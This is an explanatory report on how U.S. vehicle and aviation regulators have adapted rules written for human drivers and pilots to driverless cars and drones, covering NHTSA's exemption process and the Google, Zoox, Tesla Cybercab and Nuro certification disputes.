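# How vehicle and aviation regulators adapted rules written for human operators

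## How rules for cars and aircraft came to assume a human operator

In the United States, two federal agencies write most of the safety rules for cars and aircraft. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates motor vehicles, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, pilots and airspace. Both agencies wrote most of their rules on the assumption that a person steers the car or flies the aircraft. Companies now run driverless taxis, some without a steering wheel or pedals, and fly drones far beyond the sight of anyone on the ground. Much of the older rule text fits these machines poorly. Since the mid-2010s, the agencies and the states have interpreted the old rules broadly, exempted particular companies from them, issued permits and, more slowly, amended the rules.

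NHTSA's rules for the vehicle itself are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), a numbered series that every new vehicle must meet before sale. Congress ordered them in 1966, and the U.S. Code defines each one as a "minimum standard" for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. They cover brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags, steering columns and much else. NHTSA credits them with saving 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*, 2026), so there is good reason to be careful about making exceptions to them. But NHTSA acknowledges that the standards date from a time "when all vehicles had a human driver."

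### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driver

The federal government and the states share responsibility for regulating motor vehicles. NHTSA sets the standards for new vehicles, enforces them and manages recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law and inspect cars already on the road, as NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures* explains. States also regulate insurance and liability.

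Where a federal vehicle safety standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if it is identical to the federal one. A state cannot, for instance, require a stronger windshield wiper than NHTSA does. Its courts can still hear a lawsuit over a defective wiper, because meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. NHTSA's proposal on tire label placement, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), includes both provisions.

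These rules presume that a car and its driver are separate, but in an automated car the software that steers is part of the vehicle. It therefore falls under NHTSA's authority, yet it also seems to fall under the state's because it does the work of a licensed driver. In its 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, NHTSA kept responsibility for vehicle design and performance and left "the human driver and vehicle operations" to the states. It also urged states to let the federal government alone regulate the design and performance of automated driving technology. State transportation officials accept the federal role in vehicle design but want states and cities to remain the "primary authorities" on the rules of the road, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*.

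Neither position settles who decides whether the software drives well enough. No federal standard covers that yet, and the bar on differing state standards applies only where a federal one exists, so states have been able to pass their own laws. The Congressional Research Service counted 43 states that had passed legislation on automated vehicles by February 2026. These laws differ on whether a company may only test its vehicles or also charge for rides, and on whether a backup driver must sit in the car.

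### Certifying a car and certifying an aircraft

A carmaker needs no federal permission to sell a new model. NHTSA told one company in a letter that it "does not provide approvals of motor vehicles or motor vehicle equipment." Under an arrangement known as self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets every applicable standard, and NHTSA checks afterwards. If the agency suspects a violation or a defect, it opens an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months, and it can then require a recall. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* reported that Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, regards this system as a structural advantage for the United States.

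In U.S. aviation, a single federal agency, the FAA, certifies the aircraft, the pilot and the company before a flight, so responsibility for a drone is not split between federal and state governments as it is for a driverless car. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* section, nobody may operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate, or serve as an airman on one without an airman certificate. The U.S. Code's *Safety Regulation* chapter also lets the FAA issue other certificates, including type certificates for designs, production certificates for manufacturing and operating certificates for air carriers.

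The difference between self-certification and prior approval matters most when a rule is unclear. A carmaker can interpret an unclear standard in its own favor, certify the car and start selling it, leaving NHTSA to object afterward. An aircraft operator that lacks a certificate the FAA requires can't fly until the FAA agrees with its interpretation, however sure the operator is.

### Three ways a rule can assume a person

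Some rules require equipment that only a person would use. For example, the standard for brakes on cars and light trucks, FMVSS No. 135, includes this requirement in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Google, Zoox and Tesla have each had to face the question of whether a car without a pedal breaks this rule. Because the purpose of the standard is to stop the car, an agency can drop the pedal requirement for a driverless car and keep the required stopping distance.

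Other rules mention the driver only to specify a location in the car. FMVSS No. 110 requires a placard with tire and loading information, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), manufacturers must attach it to "the driver's side B-pillar", the post between the front and rear doors. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", so a car with no steering wheel has no driver and, read strictly, no driver's side. In April 2026, NHTSA proposed letting manufacturers of such cars use the left side instead.

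The hardest rules to adapt rely on a person's judgment. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Right-of-way rules* for aircraft, each person operating an aircraft must keep watch "so as to see and avoid other aircraft", weather permitting. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear", and the rule attaches no distance to those words. It does not need to, with a trained pilot in the cockpit. For a drone that carries a camera or a radar in place of a pilot, somebody has to decide how far off the sensor must pick up another aircraft, how often it may miss one and how wide a berth is wide enough. Replacing the pilot's eyes means writing down a level of performance that the original rule never stated. (The FAA's proposed drone rule would also change who gives way to whom.)

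A single standard can mix these assumptions. The brake standard requires warning lights "in front of and in clear view of the driver", which specifies where to mount a lamp but also assumes that a person will notice it and respond appropriately. The lamp is easy to move, but someone or something still has to respond to the warning.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Regulators take their terms for automation from SAE International, an engineering society that sorts vehicles into six levels. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. Level 1 adds continuous help with either steering or speed. Level 2 combines the two, and the driver must supervise throughout. Levels 0 through 2 all count as driver assistance.

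At Level 3, the system drives by itself in limited conditions, and a person must take over when it reaches the limits of those conditions. At Level 4, it needs no person within its conditions. A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself anywhere, but nobody sells one. The term automated driving system (ADS) applies only to these three levels and means the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, with no human driver supervising. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, including particular streets, speeds, hours and weather. A taxi service that covers one city center at moderate speeds and stops when it snows has a narrow domain but can still be Level 4.

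A highly automated car can still comply with the federal standards. Most Level 4 cars so far comply because they have kept the steering wheel and pedals, according to the Congressional Research Service. Problems arise when a manufacturer removes what NHTSA calls manually operated driving controls, the system through which an occupant steers the vehicle or controls its speed by hand or foot. NHTSA added that term to its regulations in 2022, and any vehicle with such controls must still meet all the existing requirements, whether or not it has an automated driving system.

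### The tools for a machine the text did not foresee

When a machine does not fit a rule, regulators have five main tools, which vary considerably in how much public input they allow.

| Tool | Who decides | Public comment | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The agency's lawyers, though a carmaker may act on its own reading first | No | Until the agency changes its view or the text changes |
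| Exemption: NHTSA, commercial use | NHTSA | Yes | Two years of production at a time on the grounds ADS makers usually cite, renewable |
| Exemption: NHTSA, research and demonstration | NHTSA, by letter | No | As the letter provides |
| Exemption: FAA | FAA | Usually | As the exemption provides |
| Waiver of a drone operating rule | FAA | No | Until the end date in the waiver |
| Permit | A state agency | Varies by state | Varies by state |
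| New rule | NHTSA or the FAA, often after White House review | Yes | Until the agency amends or repeals it |

An interpretation explains how a rule applies to a particular design without changing the rule. NHTSA has issued interpretation letters for decades, many on very small points. In 1975 the Oshkosh Truck Corporation asked whether the air brake standard allowed a hand lever in a truck that already had a foot brake, and NHTSA based its answer on the absence of a requirement from the standard. Another company asked whether the tire placard could go above the driver's door of a raised-roof vehicle when it fitted nowhere else. Such letters are quick, but they can't go beyond what the rule's wording allows.

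An applicant for an exemption admits that its vehicle does not comply with the rules. For commercial use, NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer under Part 555 of its regulations. The application must pass a statutory test, which for a vehicle with an automated driving system usually means showing that it is as safe as compliant vehicles. The agency must publish a notice of the application, take comments and publish its decision, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Research and demonstration vehicles go through a simpler process with no public notice. NHTSA used it for more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025, and in April 2025 opened it to vehicles built in the United States. The test for FAA exemptions in the U.S. Code is much shorter and requires only that the exemption "is in the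 public interest."

The FAA grants waivers to drone operators. The operator names the rule it wants to depart from, commonly the one that requires keeping the drone within sight, and shows that it can still make the flight safely. States issue permits that govern where and how a driverless car may run. A company with an unusual vehicle may need both a state permit and a federal exemption, because the permit cannot excuse the car from a federal standard and the exemption does not license anyone to drive.

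### How a new rule gets made

Changing the text is the only one of these tools that settles the matter for everyone, and it takes the most steps. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposal and its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may send written comments, which the agency considers before it publishes a final rule and explains its choices. For a difficult subject, the agency may first ask questions in an advance notice, before it drafts a proposal.

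The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget, reviews proposed rules that count as "significant" under a presidential order before the public sees them. NHTSA's proposal to revise the brake standard for cars without manual controls reached OIRA on May 6, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *NHTSA Sends FMVSS Update for ADS NPRM to OMB* (2026). OIRA had cleared it by June 13, the same blog reported in *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026), and NHTSA published it on June 26. After a law firm asked for more time to comment, NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period by 30 days. The tire placard proposal was too minor for OIRA review.

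By law, a vehicle standard takes effect between 180 days and one year after NHTSA issues it, unless the agency finds good cause for another date. NHTSA thinks the placard change could take effect immediately because it only removes a regulatory burden.

Congress also restricted the form of vehicle standards. The U.S. Code's *Standards* section requires each one to be practicable, to meet the need for motor vehicle safety and to "be stated in objective terms." A standard is practicable, roughly, if manufacturers can meet it with available technology at a bearable cost. Objectivity has proved the more demanding requirement. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court sent an early airbag standard back to the agency because the standard did not specify the crash-test dummy closely enough for different testers to get the same result.

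The brake standard specifies how to test whether a car complies. Testers drive the car in a lane 3.5 meters wide, in wind of no more than 5 meters per second and air between 0 and 40 °C, on pavement with a set coefficient of friction, and measure its stopping distance. Compliance therefore depends on a measurement, whereas a state licensing examiner relies mostly on judgment during a 15-minute drive with an applicant.

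This caused NHTSA few problems for half a century, because the hardest part of road safety to measure was the driver's judgment, and the states regulated drivers. A federal standard for how well an ADS drives would have to test that judgment in ways that any laboratory could repeat and that a manufacturer could use before certifying its own cars. NHTSA announced on March 10, 2026, that it was starting work on such a standard.

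## Whether a car without pedals already meets the rules: Google, Zoox and Tesla

The best outcome for a company with an unusual car is that the existing rules already allow it, because the company then needs no exemption and can build as many cars as it likes. Google asked NHTSA to read the standards that way in 2015. Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company) and Tesla later each certified a car without pedals on their own reading of the rules, without asking NHTSA first, and each drew a federal investigation. Much of the argument is about one sentence in the brake standard that requires a foot control.

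### Google asks who the driver is

On November 12, 2015, Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving car project, wrote to NHTSA about a planned car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Google had left them out because it feared that passengers would make the ride more dangerous by overriding the software. It still wanted to certify the car, and it suggested three ways to read the standards. NHTSA could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for this car and set aside every provision that used it. It could interpret "driver" as the software. Or it could interpret "the driver's position" as the left front seat, even though nobody sitting there could drive.

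NHTSA (2016) treated the software as the driver in its reply to Google of February 4, 2016. Nobody in Google's car could meet the regulatory definition of a driver because there was no steering wheel to sit behind, so the agency thought it more reasonable to call the driver "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving." Anthony Foxx, then Transportation Secretary, called this reading significant but said manufacturers still had to prove that their cars met federal standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016).

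Google still had to show that a car with software in the driver's role would comply with each of the dozens of provisions it had asked about. NHTSA's answers varied with the wording of each provision.

| Standard | What it requires | NHTSA's answer to Google |
|---|---|---|
| No. 110, tire placard | A placard on the driver's side pillar | Google may use the left side |
| No. 207, seats | "an occupant seat for the driver" | Software needs no seat |
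| No. 114, rollaway prevention | The brake must go down before the car can leave park | No foot is necessary, but NHTSA needs more information and a test |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a rear camera image for the driver | The software may receive the view, but NHTSA has no way to check that it does |
| No. 108, lighting | A headlamp switch that works by the "driver's hand or foot" | The wording rules out Google's design |
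| No. 135, brakes | A foot control for the service brakes | The wording rules out Google's design |

NHTSA had no procedure for testing whether a car driven by software met the rules for mirrors and warning lights. It agreed that a warning light could be "visible" to software, but held that a manufacturer could not certify compliance if the agency had no means of verifying it.

Redefining the driver did not resolve the brake pedal requirement, because the sentence about the foot control doesn't contain the word "driver". Google promised that its software would stop the car within the distances the standard sets. NHTSA replied that this did not overcome the "plain language" of the requirement, which the agency could not change by interpretation even if it thought the result would be good policy. It would have to amend the standard, and in the meantime Google could apply for an exemption.

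Much depended on how each standard was phrased. The rollaway standard requires "the service brake to be depressed" before the car leaves park. NHTSA readily interpreted this as not requiring a foot, because the text doesn't specify what must depress the brake, whereas the brake standard explicitly mentions a foot.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, kept the pedals. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in January 2025 that its cars had all the human controls because the law required them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025).

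### The objection NHTSA withdrew

In December 2020 NHTSA gave up part of its position. The electronic stability control standard illustrates why. To test a car against it, the agency uses a machine that turns the steering wheel through a precise series of movements. Under the Google letter, a manufacturer could not certify a car without a steering wheel, however stable the car was, because the machine would have nothing to turn.

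NHTSA (2020) called this an erroneous reading of the Safety Act, the 1966 law behind the standards. The agency must follow the test procedures when it checks a car, but a manufacturer may use other means, such as simulation or engineering analysis, to satisfy itself that the car complies. A manufacturer that acts in good faith and with reasonable care may still certify a car whose design makes the official test impossible.

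This removed the testing obstacle for much of what Google had asked about, but the brake pedal was still a problem. In a footnote to the same notice, NHTSA gave the pedal and the sun visor as examples of equipment that a standard specifically requires. On January 20, 2021, the last day for comments, Zoox filed one disagreeing, so it knew the agency's view well before it certified a car without a pedal.

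### Zoox certifies its car

Zoox's robotaxi drives in either direction, and its passengers sit facing each other. On June 30, 2022, Zoox attached a label to one of the vehicles certifying that it met every applicable federal standard, and the company announced the certification in July.

NHTSA responded on September 6 with its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, a set of written questions that the company had to answer under oath. The agency asked whether the vehicle had a driver and, if so, who or what that was, and which standards Zoox considered inapplicable because the vehicle had no human driver or no manual controls. Zoox had certified the vehicle as a passenger car, but NHTSA quoted a remark the company had made online about windshield wipers: "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue." NHTSA also restated its position that nobody could certify a vehicle without a brake pedal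 as meeting the foot-control requirement, and asked Zoox to explain in detail how it had done so.

Zoox (2022) answered on November 7. The public version omits most of its replies to individual questions but includes its overall argument. Zoox had gone through all the standards for passenger cars and asked whether each requirement applied to its design. It tested the vehicle against 20 standards using NHTSA's published procedures unchanged, against four with minor adjustments, and against three using its own methods for applying the controls. Where a rule appeared to require hardware for a human driver, Zoox considered the rule's origin and safety purpose. It also relied on the principle that federal standards should set a level of performance and leave the design to the manufacturer.

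Zoox's best precedent was a 1999 letter about a hybrid car. The standard on transmissions barred the engine starter from working while the car was in gear. Read literally, this ruled out an engine that shuts off at a red light and restarts by itself. NHTSA decided that the rule covered only starts by the driver and said it would update the text later. Zoox wanted NHTSA to read the pedal requirement just as flexibly.

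On March 3, 2023, NHTSA opened audit query AQ23001, an investigation into how Zoox had certified its vehicle. The agency wanted to know how far Zoox had relied on test procedures it had created itself or on deciding that standards were "inapplicable due to the unique configuration of the vehicle" (NHTSA, 2023).

In 2024 three NHTSA employees inspected a Zoox vehicle at a company facility in Las Vegas, using calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. Their report, which the agency sent to Zoox that December, listed apparent violations of eight standards, according to a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer published in March 2025. The vehicle had no brake pedal, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers or defoggers, and its windshield was not made of the required type of glass. Zoox replied that the missing equipment made sense only for a human driver. That reasonably explains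 the lack of mirrors and a brake pedal, but not the glass, which could matter to passengers in a crash whether or not a human is driving. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, agreed that the findings did not show the vehicle to be inherently unsafe.

That June, Zoox changed course and applied for a demonstration exemption to resolve the matter. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith on a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It argued that the remaining requirements were ambiguous because NHTSA had already accepted cars without a driver's seat or some manual controls. It suggested that NHTSA could settle this by interpretation, but acknowledged that the agency considered an exemption the only route. Zoox would not charge passengers during the demonstration.

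NHTSA (2025) granted the exemption on August 4, 2025, and closed the investigation the same day, 29 months after opening it. By then it covered 64 vehicles. Zoox had to remove or obscure every statement that they complied with all applicable standards. The exemption left out certain 2023 vehicles, which Zoox had already taken off public roads. The agency closed the case without a final ruling on whether the vehicles had violated the standards, so the question was still open when Tesla took it up. (Zoox has since obtained a separate exemption that lets it charge for rides.)

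### The Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002 the same day. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) put the number of vehicles at about 1,000, although Tesla had started with only a small number of them in service. Tesla had told the agency that it had certified the car as compliant with all applicable standards. The agency said it would examine how far that certification depended on deciding that some standards were "inapplicable to the Cybercab", almost the same issue it had raised with Zoox.

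Tesla has a commercial reason to take the risk. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wants to build Cybercabs by the millions, and a commercial exemption would limit the company to 2,500 a year. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) described Tesla as betting either that its reading of the rules would survive or that the government would change them before the disagreement mattered. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, had told investors that the company had been open with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and felt it had "a partner there". When NHTSA announced the audit, however, it said the existing standards "remain in force" until it finishes rewriting them.

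On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests. The agency quoted the foot-control sentence, reminded Tesla that a manufacturer can't certify compliance with it without a foot-operated brake, and asked how the Cybercab complied. It also asked for any evidence that the cars failed a standard, including tests Tesla considered invalid, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*.

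In three of the requests, NHTSA raised a possibility that had not come up with Zoox. It asked whether a person could drive the Cybercab with temporarily attached controls, whether Tesla had relied on such controls when it certified the car, and, if so, how Tesla could lawfully remove them. Federal law prohibits making required safety equipment inoperative. The questions do not establish that Tesla did any of this.

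Tesla had until September 30 to answer. It asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on November 6 that Tesla had responded, but that its public filing was one sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information. NHTSA had announced no finding by then. Zoox also kept much of its answer confidential, but outsiders can read and challenge its legal reasoning.

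### Does the pedal rule bind a car with no pedal?

Since Tesla's own reasoning is secret, the available versions of it are second-hand. Gear Live (2026) summarized it as the view that a rule about a brake pedal cannot bind a car that has none. Together with Zoox's letter, that suggests an argument along these lines:

1. A manufacturer has to meet only the standards that are "applicable" to its vehicle.
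2. Whether a requirement is applicable depends on the vehicle's design as well as its class.
3. The foot-control sentence regulates how a human driver works the brakes. In a car that no human can drive, it has nothing to regulate.
4. So a car without a pedal complies with the brake standard as long as it stops as the standard requires.

The first premise restates the statute. The second is true of some requirements. The rule about pressing the brake before shifting out of park covers only vehicles with an automatic transmission that has a park position. Another standard requires a readiness indicator only in vehicles with a device that deploys in a rollover to keep people from being thrown out. If a manufacturer leaves out one of these parts, the corresponding rule does not apply, and nobody considers the omission a way of cheating.

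But in these cases the text states the condition. The brake standard reads, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control," without adding "if equipped with a pedal." The subject of that sentence is the service brakes, which the Cybercab has. The parking brake rule allows "either a hand or foot control", so the drafters knew how to offer a choice.

The third premise, which rests on the purpose of the rule, is persuasive as policy. A pedal exists so that a person can stop the car, and NHTSA describes stopping distance as the "primary safety purpose" of the brake standard. The Safety Act also defines a standard as one for performance, which gives some support to the idea that the agency shouldn't dictate hardware. But if the foot-control sentence goes further than the Act permits, that is a reason to amend it or challenge it in court, and it doesn't change what the sentence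 means.

Zoox's approach lets the manufacturer decide that a rule has lost its purpose, and the manufacturer will usually be confident that it has. NHTSA was not confident in 2016, when it suggested that Google might reconsider its view that no occupant would ever need a brake pedal. It also found that Google had not yet shown that other driver-related requirements were unnecessary for its car. The pedal and the other requirements may well turn out to be unnecessary. But without some check, a company could leave out a safety feature, declare the rule about that feature pointless for its design and certify the car. Taken literally, the idea that a rule about a part applies only to cars with that part would abolish most equipment requirements, including those for seat belts.

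In its 1999 letter on hybrids, NHTSA did depart from a literal reading to fit a new technology. But the agency made that decision itself, after a manufacturer had described its design. It also had a plausible narrower reading available, because a ban on starting the engine in gear can refer to starts by the driver. A requirement for a "foot control" is hard to interpret as allowing a car with no foot control, and NHTSA had already rejected that interpretation twice, in 2016 and 2020, when Zoox certified its vehicle.

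NHTSA's current proposals to change the standards suggest that a car without pedals does not meet the existing rules. Its brake proposal would apply the pedal requirement only to vehicles with manually operated driving controls, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA says this proposal "removes requirements". NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* would "except" cars without manual controls from having to display the selected gear. Neither change would be needed if the requirements already applied only to vehicles with manual controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring also reads the present text this way, describing the pedal rule as an "unworkable regulatory barrier" for cars without those controls.

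But a proposal to change a rule doesn't prove that the current text forbids what the change would allow, because agencies also amend rules to make explicit what they already allow. NHTSA told Google in 2016 that it could put the tire placard on the left side of the car, and ten years later it proposed amending the rule to say so. For the pedal, the stronger evidence is the rule's wording and NHTSA's consistent reading of it since 2016, under presidents of both parties.

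On balance, NHTSA's reading is much stronger, and Tesla would benefit from another argument. It might base one on temporary controls, accepting that the pedal rule applies but maintaining that the car had a pedal when Tesla certified it. That would avoid the dispute over the word "applicable", but Tesla would then have to explain why removing the pedal does not make required equipment inoperative.

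### What the company may do first, and what NHTSA can do later

Because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, none of this had to stop either company from putting cars on the road. NHTSA explained in 2020 that the law imposes two separate duties on manufacturers. The vehicle must comply with the safety standards, and the manufacturer must not certify it if, using reasonable care, it has "reason to know the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect." A company could breach the first duty through an honest mistake. It is less clear whether a company breaches the second by acting on a legal theory that the regulator has already rejected, and NHTSA did not answer that question when it closed the Zoox case.

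NHTSA usually checks compliance by buying new cars and testing them. It could not buy a Zoox, because the company keeps the vehicles in its own fleet, so it had to rely on questions and an inspection. Its questions carry legal force. In the 2022 order, the agency warned Zoox that an incomplete or untruthful answer could cost up to $24,423 a day, to a maximum of about $122 million, and that falsifying or withholding information could lead to up to 15 years in prison. A company that answers fully and truthfully does not incur these penalties, even if its legal argument is bad.

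If NHTSA finds a violation, it can require a recall, which works well for a faulty part. But a brake pedal and mirrors would be hard to add to a vehicle whose passengers sit facing each other, so a recall would probably mean taking the fleet off the road. That is a serious threat to a manufacturer, but an awkward one for an agency whose leaders want more automated vehicles in use. NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption instead.

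An open investigation does not by itself stop a company from operating its vehicles. By March 2025 Zoox had carried employees and guests on thousands of trips in California and Nevada, and it said in its exemption application that it would keep operating while NHTSA considered the request. Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Washington Post that the company's strategy was to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later." States could have intervened. California requires automated vehicles to comply with the federal standards, but its motor vehicle department noted only that the federal review was continuing. Nevada's department took no action either, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

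Delay therefore favors the company, especially when the rules are about to change. But a new rule would not cover every Cybercab, because a car has to meet the standards in effect on the day it is built, and new standards usually apply only to later vehicles. NHTSA proposes that its changes to the wiper and defroster standards, for example, apply to vehicles built from 180 days after it publishes the final rule. Unless the agency provides otherwise, the roughly 1,000 Cybercabs in the audit would remain subject to the old wording on the foot control. Tesla could seek a demonstration exemption for them, as Zoox did, without giving up its view of the law. Zoox, however, had agreed not to charge fares, a commitment that would be awkward for Tesla because its taxi service is already operating.

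## The first exemption petitions: GM, Ford and Nuro, 2018 to 2024

In 2016, NHTSA told Google that it could apply for an exemption for its car without a brake pedal. General Motors (GM) petitioned for an exemption for its own driverless car in January 2018. By early 2022, GM, Ford and Nuro, a company that makes delivery robots, had filed four petitions between them. NHTSA granted only Nuro's, for a small electric vehicle that carries groceries at no more than 25 miles per hour. The companies withdrew the other three before NHTSA decided them.

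| Petition | Filed | Published for comment | Rules involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, Zero-Emission Autonomous Vehicle | January 2018 | March 19, 2019 | Parts of 16 standards | GM withdrew it in 2020 |
| Nuro, R2X | October 23, 2018 | March 19, 2019 | Three requirements of one standard | NHTSA granted it on February 11, 2020 |
| Ford | July 2021 | July 21, 2022 | Parts of seven standards | Ford withdrew it in 2023 |
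| GM, Cruise Origin | February 17, 2022 | July 21, 2022 | Parts of six standards | GM withdrew it in October 2024 |

### The statutory test

The U.S. Code's *General exemptions* section lets the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated the power to NHTSA, exempt vehicles temporarily from a safety standard. NHTSA must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the Safety Act. It must also find that the application meets at least one of four bases:

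- Hardship: compliance would cause "substantial economic hardship" to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- New safety feature: the exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- Low emissions: the exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering that vehicle's safety.
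- Equal overall safety: compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle with an "overall safety level at least equal" to that of nonexempt vehicles.

Only a manufacturer that built 10,000 vehicles or fewer in its most recent year of production can claim hardship, which rules out GM and Ford. A hardship exemption can last up to three years. Exemptions on the other bases are limited to two years and 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, so a company can build at most 5,000 before it has to renew.

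The time limit applies to building the vehicles. They can stay on the road afterward, but they remain subject to the exemption's terms for life, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. A manufacturer that wants to renew must pass the same test again. If it applies at least 60 days before the exemption expires, it can keep building the vehicles until NHTSA decides. Exemptions used to cover only vehicles built on or after their effective date, but NHTSA removed that restriction in a 2026 interim rule.

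NHTSA makes the public-interest finding after the required notice and comment. The agency has wide discretion in making it, and has considered effects on innovation, consumers and the environment as well as on safety. For the Cruise Origin, NHTSA sought comments on jobs, energy use, wheelchair access and service to poorer neighborhoods. GM gave eight reasons an exemption would be in the public interest, including that it would help the United States shape norms for automated vehicles.

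### What equal safety means without a driver

An applicant that claims equal overall safety must submit "a detailed analysis" comparing its vehicle with nonexempt vehicles. The statute does not specify which ones. For most of NHTSA's history this mattered little, because safety-based petitions averaged one or two a year and typically involved a single vehicle function that the applicant had already tested.

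A driverless car is harder to compare because many standards protect people only if the driver acts. A mirror prevents a crash only when the driver looks in it and reacts. The brake standard limits how far a car travels after the driver presses the pedal, but not how long the driver takes to notice a child in the road. If the comparison vehicle has a human driver, the applicant has to show that its software detects hazards, decides and reacts at least as well as a person, and no federal standard defines how to measure that.

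NHTSA first faced this comparison with GM's 2018 petition. Fourteen months after receiving it, the agency was still working out what would count as proof, and it put 28 questions to the public in *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2019). It asked whether it should assess the software against the average human driver, how to evaluate a left turn through oncoming traffic, whether computer simulations could serve as evidence, and how to judge a car that GM had not yet produced.

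NHTSA can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the exempted vehicle with a compliant version that runs the same software, as it did with Nuro. The software then doesn't affect the comparison, so the applicant only has to show that the missing equipment does not matter.

### How Nuro got its exemption

Nuro's R2X had no seats and no manual controls. Because it was light and slow, it counted as a low-speed vehicle, a class that NHTSA created in 1998 for the golf-cart-sized electric cars then appearing on public roads. At the time, these vehicles had to meet only one standard, FMVSS No. 500, which does not require a steering wheel or pedals. Nuro therefore needed no permission to leave out the driver. Within two months of applying for an exemption, it was testing grocery deliveries in Scottsdale, Arizona, with the R1, a very similar driverless vehicle that it had certified as compliant.

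The R2X needed an exemption from rules on mirrors, windshields and rear cameras. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) addresses each in turn.

Mirrors let a driver see behind the vehicle. The R2X's software used cameras and other sensors instead, so NHTSA found that mirrors would add nothing. Exterior mirrors also stick out and can hit pedestrians or cyclists, so leaving them off might make the vehicle slightly safer.

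The windshield rule requires glass that a driver can see through and that protects occupants from cuts and ejection, but the R2X had no driver or occupants. Nuro also argued that a heavy windshield would need rigid supports, which would interfere with a soft front end designed to cushion a pedestrian in a crash. NHTSA gave this argument no weight because Nuro had not documented how well the front end worked.

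The camera rule requires the rearview image to disappear once the vehicle has finished backing up, so that it does not distract the driver. Nuro wanted the rear cameras to stay on at all times, and NHTSA saw no risk that this would distract software.

Nuro also asked to skip parts of the rear-camera test, because NHTSA had told Google in a letter that a manufacturer could not certify a car the agency had no way to test. The test calls for a full fuel tank and an adjusted driver's seat, and the R2X had neither. NHTSA accepted Nuro's substitutes, a fully charged battery and a remote operator's seat. But it added that the Google letter had "diverged, without explanation" from its longstanding position, and it formally corrected the letter ten months later.

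Nuro's R2X needed no exemption from the seat belt requirement. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators feared this would set a precedent that let manufacturers decide which rules applied to them. NHTSA replied that the rule requires a belt at each designated seating position, and the R2X had no seating positions.

Nuro applied on the low-emission basis, although the mirror and windshield requirements had nothing to do with its electric motor. Two commenters objected, and one was concerned that this basis allows some loss of safety. NHTSA answered that the law requires the vehicle to be low-emission but doesn't require the exemption to relate to its motor. The agency also found no loss of safety, so it approved the petition on the equal-safety basis as well.

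In the most serious objection, the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, argued that the standards assume human judgment, so Nuro should have to show that its software would react as a person using mirrors would. NHTSA replied that the statute required it to compare the R2X's safety with that of a compliant version, which would have the same software. It therefore considered how well the software drove "not germane" to the finding.

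This reasoning fits the comparative wording of the statute, but it means that a vehicle with dangerous software could pass if a compliant version of it were equally dangerous. NHTSA relied on its power to recall defective vehicles and on the exemption's conditions to deal with that risk, which was reasonable for a slow vehicle with nobody inside. Refusing the exemption would also have achieved little, because Nuro could legally have run the same software in a vehicle with mirrors and a windshield.

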